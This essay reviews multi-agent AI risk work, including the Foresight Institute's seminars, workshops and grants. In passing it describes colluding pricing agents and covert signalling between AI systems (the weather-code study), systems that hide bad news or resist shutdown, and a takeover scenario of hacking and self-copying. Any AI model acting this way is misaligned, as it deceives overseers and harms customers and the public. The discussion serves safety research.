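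In an invented example, two bookshops let AI agents set the price of the same rare book. Each morning, one agent sets its price 2% below its rival's. Each afternoon, the other sets its price 10% above the first, because its shop has better reviews. Either rule is harmless against a competitor with a steady price. Together they raise the price by 7.8% a day (0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078), so a $20 book costs about $190 after 30 days. Neither agent has malfunctioned, and a test of either one alone would find nothing wrong.

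Hammond and colleagues described such problems at length in a 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals issued with Google DeepMind and three other funders, lists the main ones:

- collusion
- conflict
- destabilising dynamics, as in the bookshop example
- emergent agency, where a group behaves like an agent in its own right
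- security weaknesses that appear only when agents interact

According to the call, most groups of agents today work for a single owner, and mixed groups with many owners are only beginning to appear. The society of AI systems the organisers describe has therefore had little testing.

The call also draws on a Google DeepMind paper, "Distributional AGI Safety", which considers how a coordinated network of narrower systems could become highly capable as a whole, even though none of them has general intelligence. In that case, the specialised systems the organisers hope for could still produce a general AI together. The British research agency ARIA, another of the funders, supports the organisers' approach, arguing that tools for making secure contracts between agents could help preserve a world of many independent parties.

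### Would competition make AI systems selfish?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI systems already face a form of natural selection. Maarten Boudry, in *The Selfish Machine. Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, sets out this argument to dispute it. According to the argument, companies compete fiercely and keep and copy the systems that do best, so selfish systems can spread even if nobody wants them. If a system that hides bad news or resists interruption earns more money, later systems will tend to resemble it. After enough rounds of selection, AI systems might have something like the drives for survival and dominance that evolution gave animals.

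Boudry, a philosopher of science at Ghent University, gave the talk in 2025 and based it on work with Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen. He used a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In the wild, the animals that survive and breed pass on their traits, and nobody chooses them. Dogs evolved differently because people bred the friendly and obedient ones. Boudry thinks developers can select AI systems for helpfulness in the same way, and that AI systems are unlikely to become selfish even in a competitive race. But he agrees that truly blind selection, where people let AI systems "go feral" and compete like wild animals, could be very dangerous.

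The comparison with dogs works best when the person choosing can see the trait that matters. A breeder who lives with a dog soon learns whether it bites. A developer mostly sees how a system behaves in tests, and a system that can recognise a test may behave well only when tested. Customers also choose for profit. If a pricing agent makes money by colluding with its rivals, its owner sees the profit and may never learn how the agent made it. Developers and customers choose these systems deliberately but can't see some of the traits they are selecting for, so Boudry's exception may cover a good part of the ordinary market.

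AI systems might also seek power without evolution. A system with the goal of curing a disease has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't cure anything afterwards. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Boudry discusses this separately in the recording, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*. Breeding for friendliness would help only if it also changed how a system pursued its goals.

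Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was less worried about takeover than about unintended effects. King reports that Norvig mentioned cheap surveillance for totalitarian governments. Norvig also pointed out that people already live with corporations and governments, which are non-human entities they can only partly predict. He expected AI to be partly predictable too, but thought it dangerous that AI could change much faster. This is a problem for the organisers' model, because constitutional checks work only as fast as courts and elections.

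Ramez Naam, a recent speaker, is sceptical of both utopias and dystopias, and his view is closer to Norvig's than to Hendrycks's. The Foresight Institute also lists a recent talk by Anders Sandberg, "Law, Liberty and Leviathan: AI and the Future of Human Autonomy". "Leviathan" is Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep everyone else in order, which is the kind of power the organisers want to prevent.

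### Could one system outgrow the rest?

The organisers don't rule out an AI takeover. Their chapter quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's scenario, in which an AI system breaks into most of the world's computers, runs millions of copies of itself and uses them to become more intelligent. They also accept that voluntary rules could collapse if one party became nearly as large as everyone else combined. They hope to prevent this with secure computers, defenders who watch one another, and specialised AI systems useful enough that nobody gains much from a single all-purpose system.

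Whether that would work depends partly on whether an early lead grows. If two systems both double their capability every three months and one starts three months later, the later one will always have half the capability of the first. A few such rivals together could exceed the leader's capability. But if two systems start level and one doubles every three months while the other doubles every four, the faster one will be four times as capable after two years and 16 times as capable after four. A system that can improve itself might gain this kind of growing lead.

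Vinding argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that fast progress could be spread across something like an economy rather than concentrated in one system. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that teams playing a simulation game often reached transformative AI at the same time, which left several winners. This shows only what players find plausible and doesn't predict how real AI systems will develop. It is also only mildly encouraging for the organisers, because the games generally included espionage and cyberwarfare, and cooperation was a major challenge.

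Duettmann's later post, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, comes closest to a reply to critics. Duettmann admits that a world of many AI systems could spread the means of mass attack and leave everyone exposed to repeated takeover attempts, but weighs these risks against the book's objections to a world government and against dangers such as permanent rule by one set of values. Duettmann concludes that many systems might be "the lesser evil", without estimating how likely any of these dangers are.

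### Would AI systems cooperate at people's expense?

Peter McCluskey's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) responds to the book in detail. He argues that the US Constitution works because politicians can collude only to a limited extent. He says AI systems will have better tools for cooperation than people do, and will probably cooperate more with one another than with people.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes one such tool, which Andrew Critch and colleagues have studied. Suppose Alice and Bob each gain 3 if both keep a deal and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, the one who breaks it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Each gains more by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, so without enforcement or trust they both end up with 1.

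Two programs that can read each other's code can do better if each follows the rule "keep the deal if I can prove the other will keep it". A result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem shows how both programs can find the proof, even though the rule looks circular, so they keep the deal and gain 3 each. A program that always cheats can't exploit the rule, because nobody can prove it will keep the deal. People have no source code to show, so an AI system might find another AI system a safer partner than a person.

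Eliezer Yudkowsky expects advanced systems to merge their goals and so treat people as a single power would. McCluskey thinks the truth is somewhere between this and Foresight's optimism, partly because a system might lie about which code it is running. He compares people's position to that of cats, which are good at getting people to feed them but can't influence the decision when people cooperate to have them spayed.

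Some experimental evidence of covert communication already exists. *Welcome New Players* describes a study in which de Witt and colleagues gave an AI system bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal this, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. The remark meant little to human observers, but a second AI system worked out the warning and changed its investment decision. The study shows that AI systems can signal in this way, but it doesn't show that they will choose to do so against people.

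Foresight co-founder K. Eric Drexler has suggested ways to make collusion between AI systems harder. Developers can ask several different systems for answers and have others criticise them, since any one critic could expose a deception. They can also start each task with a fresh copy of a system that has no memory of earlier tasks, and give it only the information it needs. McCluskey thinks these measures are affordable but that ordinary developers won't bother with them unless they are already worried about collusion. He gives Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution. Duettmann's post lists collusion between AI agents as an open question and proposes giving people their own AI assistants to negotiate for them, which would help only if the assistants kept acting in their users' interests.

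### What would people have to trade?

The organisers raise this question themselves, and part of their answer is comparative advantage. This is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up the least to produce.

The principle doesn't guarantee anyone a living. Suppose a person can translate four pages an hour and an AI system does the same work for one cent a page. No customer will pay the person more than four cents an hour. If AI systems do every other job just as cheaply, changing jobs won't help. Both sides may still gain from a trade, but the person can't live on four cents an hour. Norvig said in 2021 that AI complements human labour instead of replacing it. That would avoid this problem, but it may not stay true as AI systems take on whole jobs.

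A reader of Duettmann's LessWrong version compared people to orangutans, which have gained nothing from voluntary trade between humans. The book partly answers this comparison. It attributes the harm people do to animals to the lack of rules for dealings between species, and says that people can set boundaries for AI systems because they build them. Orangutans never had that chance, and people will have it only while they control how AI systems are designed.

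The same reader's deeper objection was that people make systematic mistakes about their own interests, so a much more intelligent system could offer them deals that they would accept but that would leave them worse off. Screening out those deals would require knowing what is good for people, which is much of the alignment problem that the organisers hoped consent would let them avoid.

McCluskey adds a case in which nobody makes a deal. Computers give off heat, and enough AI systems could warm the Earth until the heat restricted biological life. It isn't clear whether the organisers' rule would count this as an involuntary interaction, or who would enforce the rule if it did.

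People might keep some bargaining power in other ways. A commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggested that if two superintelligent systems were in conflict, human support could decide which one won. That would require the systems to be closely matched and unable to reach a deal with each other. People who own land or shares in AI companies could live on the income, as long as AI systems respected their property. People who own nothing would still depend on others' generosity or on taxes, which are compulsory. In the post itself, Duettmann asks whether new forms of property and capital could protect people in an economy of AI agents, but doesn't propose any.

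## How is the series related to Foresight's workshops and AI safety grants?

The founders were working on the seminars' central idea well before 2021. In March 2017, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann presented a paper at a UCLA colloquium on "decentralized approaches" to the risks from cyberattacks, nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The Foresight Institute also held a yearly meeting on AGI strategy from 2017 to 2019. Foresight concluded from the first meeting that planning for particular dangers was more useful than refining estimates of when AGI would arrive. The 2018 meeting was about coordination, especially between the United States and China. Foresight reasoned that a race would leave too little time to work out ethics, alignment and computer security. At the June 2019 meeting, participants looked for ways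 to turn rivalries between AI developers into cooperation.

These meetings dealt mostly with policy. The 2021 seminars gave much more room to technology, and so did the workshops that followed.

### The workshops

Miller chaired the first technical workshop, in San Francisco in 2022. *2022 Crypto, Security, AI Workshop* (Foresight Institute, 2022) lists Gernot Heiser among the participants. Most of the talks were about cryptography and cryptocurrency. Juan Benet, founder of the company Protocol Labs, spoke on "Crypto Tools for Paretotopia", and Ying Tong Lai presented an "Intelligent Cooperation Tech Tree", probably a forerunner of the Secure AI Tech Tree (Foresight Institute, 2022).

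By July 2023, AI had become central to the workshops. In *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2023) report inviting sixty researchers, engineers and funders to the Internet Archive in San Francisco for two days. The workshop focused on how cryptography and security could help people cooperate, and how to extend those tools to AI systems. After short talks, working groups devised projects and attendees voted for the most promising.

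Jan Leike spoke about how to make AI systems follow human intentions, a problem the founders hoped voluntary rules would make less important. He described OpenAI's new Superalignment team, to which the company had promised 20% of its computing power. Leike didn't expect current alignment methods to work on systems far more intelligent than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

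Lewis Hammond's talk on "delegation games" was closer to the seminars. In these games, people send AI agents to act for them. This can fail because of a control problem, in which an agent doesn't do what its owner wants, or a cooperation problem, in which every agent serves its owner faithfully but the group still gets a bad result. One measure of the cooperation problem is the price of anarchy, which is the highest total payoff available divided by the total in the worst outcome where no agent could gain by changing only its own choice.

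In the deal from the discussion of programs that read each other's code, the total is highest, at 6, when Alice and Bob both keep the deal. Loyal agents with no way to trust each other both break it, for a total of 2, so the price of anarchy is 6/2 = 3. Making the agents more loyal wouldn't lower this ratio. However, the measure adds Alice's gains to Bob's, which Miller avoided doing because two parties may have no common scale.

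One of the three winning projects was about collusion between AI agents. The group proposed simulations to find out which rules make collusion easier, such as letting agents talk in private or keep the same identity for a long time. Possible remedies included replacing agents often and giving them different goals. The group admitted that these remedies could also block useful cooperation, and that tools for detecting collusion could become tools for surveillance. Limiting how long agents keep an identity would also be a problem for the seminars' approach, because Miller recommends reputation as a remedy for broken promises, and reputation depends on lasting identities.

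Sixty experts attended the next workshop, at the Salesforce Tower in San Francisco on 14 and 15 May 2024. Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) summarises the talks. Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, proposed a simple defence against the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, and a thief gains little from a small part of them. A company can therefore cap the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold the weights, though this would not stop someone from physically removing a disk. At one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take 23 days, which would give security staff time to notice.

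Lisa Thiergart spoke for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which doubted that anyone would solve alignment before AGI arrived and wanted regulation to allow more time. She thought a single set of rules was more likely in a world with one dominant AI power. With many powers, countries would write different rules and might compete to loosen them, although defences would also be more varied. These regulatory problems are a drawback of the multipolar future that the founders prefer.

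Foresight planned another edition for 2025, but Foresight Institute's *Workshops* lists only one workshop from that year, on neurotechnology. The list is incomplete, since it omits a 2025 workshop on AI and longevity that Foresight reported in a newsletter.

Foresight held two related events in July 2026. The first, in Seoul, was about using AI to strengthen democracy, and Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* names the foundation as co-host. The second, in Berlin, was for about 80 people. According to Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop*, ML Sudo spoke there, and Pascal Berrang spoke about using zero-knowledge proofs to verify safety properties. Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney also contributed. In September 2026, according to Trustworthy Systems, he reported on the state of "time protection" for seL4. Heiser had listed time protection as unfinished research in 2021.

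### The grants

The workshops and grants have been connected from the start. In 2023, Duettmann and colleagues told workshop attendees about a new AI safety grant before its official launch and encouraged them to apply, perhaps with the projects they had just worked on. Foresight launched the grant programme that August and has since changed its size and scope several times.

| Date | Money offered | Areas |
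|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1–1.2 million a year | Neurotechnology; cryptography and security; safe multipolar scenarios |
| November 2024 | $1.5–2 million a year | The same three, plus automated research and forecasting |
| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million a year | The same four, later divided into 39 specific requests |
| First half of 2026 | About $3 million a year | Seven areas, including longevity and nanotechnology |
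| Call closing 31 October 2026 | Typically $30,000–100,000 per grant | Local computing power; coordination and accountability; AI-first science |

The terms in Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) allowed single grants of more than $300,000. They excluded general alignment research, apparently because many other funders already focus on it.

Foresight now makes these grants through its AI Nodes, hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer money, office space and computing power. It announced the hubs in *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* to celebrate its fortieth anniversary, and has since added a partner node in Cape Town. The figure of $3 million a year comes from an earlier version of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. Since that sum also covered longevity and nanotechnology, spending on AI safety probably fell from its 2025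 level.

The same page lists the funders as Protocol Labs, Gigafund, 100 Plus Capital and unnamed private donors. Protocol Labs also sponsored the 2024 workshop, as did Miller's company, Agoric. Both companies also sponsor the Norm Hardy Prize, which Foresight introduced alongside the grants in *Foresight AI Safety Grant & Computer Security Prize Launch*. The prize pays $10,000 a year for work that makes the secure way of using a computer the easy way. Object capabilities need this kind of work because they fail when users approve every request.

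### Which themes carried over

The cryptography and security grants continue the technical seminars most directly. These grants have covered formal verification, privacy-preserving computation and methods for checking an AI system without seeing its secrets. In its 2023 grant terms, Foresight sought work on "pareto-preferred and positive-sum dynamics" in multipolar scenarios, using the vocabulary of the founders' book.

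Foresight Institute's *II. Coordination and accountability*, part of the 2026 call, develops the book's idea of cooperation without shared values. It invites projects based on Andrew Critch's proposal that agents coordinate on boundaries. Alice and Bob can agree not to enter each other's homes, read each other's files or alter each other's code, even if they disagree about the best future. If a negotiation fails, each keeps what they had. Foresight calls boundaries "Schelling points", which are choices so obvious that people can settle on them without discussion. Walls and skin are obvious boundaries, but factory smoke drifts across property lines, so someone still has to decide what counts as a violation. Boundaries also protect whatever division of wealth exists when the parties agree on them.

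The same call asks for work on AI insurance and cites Robin Hanson, one of the first seminar speakers, on liability for AI that improves itself very quickly. Liability is difficult here because the worst harm would be larger than anyone could pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. It therefore has too little reason to be careful, and an insurer with limited funds would set the premium too low. Foresight suggests studying liability for near-misses, which would charge companies while they can still pay.

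Neurotechnology doesn't come from the seminars. Foresight hopes that an AI system copied from a human brain would share human values because of its origin, whereas the seminars began with Hanson's argument that peace has never depended on shared values. An emulated person could also be malicious, which is one of the book's objections to a world government. Longevity and nanotechnology come from Foresight's other programmes.

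Local computing power fits the founders' dislike of central control, but it conflicts with advice given at their workshop. In 2024 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued for controlling AI through its hardware, because the supply chain for AI chips is limited while software spreads easily. Nations would agree on limits, and the chips would help enforce them, much as a stolen iPhone can be disabled remotely. In the 2026 call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers funding for computing power that individuals or communities "physically own and control". Such machines would protect their owners from a company or government that wanted to cut them off, but they would also be harder to inspect or stop if someone used them to build something dangerous.

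### From talks to grants to results

One workshop talk was followed by a grant on the same topic. In 2023 Keenan Pepper, then at Salesforce, spoke about embedded agents, whose thinking takes place inside the world they act on. A chess program can't change its own code by moving a piece, but an AI system with access to the computer it runs on might alter its own memory or goals. Pepper proposed studying this in simple, closed environments before it happens on the internet. One idea was a game in which agents do well only if they reveal their internal states to their opponents. By May 2024 Pepper had a Foresight grant for "Embedded Agency Playgrounds". Foresight's description from that time includes the plan but no findings.

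The work on boundaries went a little further. One group at the 2023 workshop tried to define them in a form that a machine could use, and considered a statistical tool called a Markov blanket. Let *I* be the state of a cell's interior, *B* its membrane and *O* its surroundings. The membrane is a Markov blanket if

P(*I* | *B*, *O*) = P(*I* | *B*),

which means that once you know the state of the membrane, the surroundings tell you nothing more about the interior. This can locate a boundary, but it can't show whether anyone has a right to cross it. A surgeon and a mugger both cut through skin.

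Chris Lakin, who attended that workshop, received a grant for a meeting of 13 researchers in Austin in February 2024. They produced new research directions and a possible definition of "boundary protocols", and planned a second meeting. Foresight still considers the topic promising enough to include in its 2026 call, although the definition has not yet proved useful in a working system.

Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford, who worked on the experiment in which one AI system warned another by talking about the weather, provides a clearer example of a published result. In a mid-2025 newsletter, the Foresight Institute reported that he had published a review of multi-agent security as part of its grants programme. The review, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), covers threats that arise or grow when agents interact, such as agents colluding through hidden messages or a harmful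 instruction spreading from one agent to the next. Free-form communication makes agents more useful but also gives them more ways to hide what they are doing, so stricter security may reduce performance. The review classifies threats and proposes further research, but does not provide a tested defence. Its references now include work from 2026, so Schroeder de Witt has updated it since the newsletter.

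Joel Pyykkö and Roland Pihlakas used Foresight's support to build a benchmark for groups of AI agents in the Aintelope project. The benchmark places agents in small simulated worlds. In some tests an agent needs food but loses points for eating too much, and in others it has to leave enough for another agent. A system trained only to collect as much as possible would do badly at both. Gunnar Zarncke of Aintelope later contributed to the 2026 Berlin workshop.

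### Did the seminars lead to the grants?

The overlap in people is modest. The current version of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists 36 people and organisations as current or past grantees. At least four have a link to the seminars: Miller, Heiser, Georgios Kaissis and OpenMined, whose founder Andrew Trask gave a talk. The list also includes longevity and nanotechnology grants. It gives no dates for these four grantees, so some of their grants may have come before the talks.

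The grants are more closely linked to the workshops than to the seminars. Of the 11 grants described in Foresight's 2024 workshop report, three went to people who had attended the 2023 workshop: Pepper, Lakin and David Bloomin, who studies how cooperation emerges among simulated agents. All three worked on multipolar scenarios. None of the five grantees in security and cryptography appears on the 2023 list of participants.

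Duettmann has said that the book gives context for the grants, and the 2023 workshop report presents the workshop as building on the book. But when Foresight announced the grants, it didn't mention the seminars, and justified the grants by the chance that AGI would arrive soon and the neglect of certain research areas. The 2017 paper suggests a simpler explanation for much of the overlap: the same few people have favoured decentralised approaches throughout and have built one programme after another around them. The seminars probably helped them find speakers, applicants and specific topics. The jump to about $5 million a year in 2025 must have depended more on donors.

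Miller's roles show how small this circle is. Miller co-founded the seminar group, chaired two of the workshops, appears on the list of grantees and, according to Foresight Institute's *Mark Miller*, is a senior fellow. Foresight requires applicants to disclose their connections to it, but its list doesn't give the size or purpose of Miller's grant.

There seems to be no independent evaluation of the grants. The Future of Life Institute paid for the final version of the Tech Tree and supported the Seoul workshop, so at least one outside funder thinks well of Foresight's work, though it is also a partner. Foresight reviews proposals itself before sending the strongest to technical advisers, and grantees report their progress to Foresight. In its latest call, for the 2026 round, Foresight requires grantees to publish their code, data and results, which it only preferred under earlier terms,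 so outsiders will be able to check more of the work.
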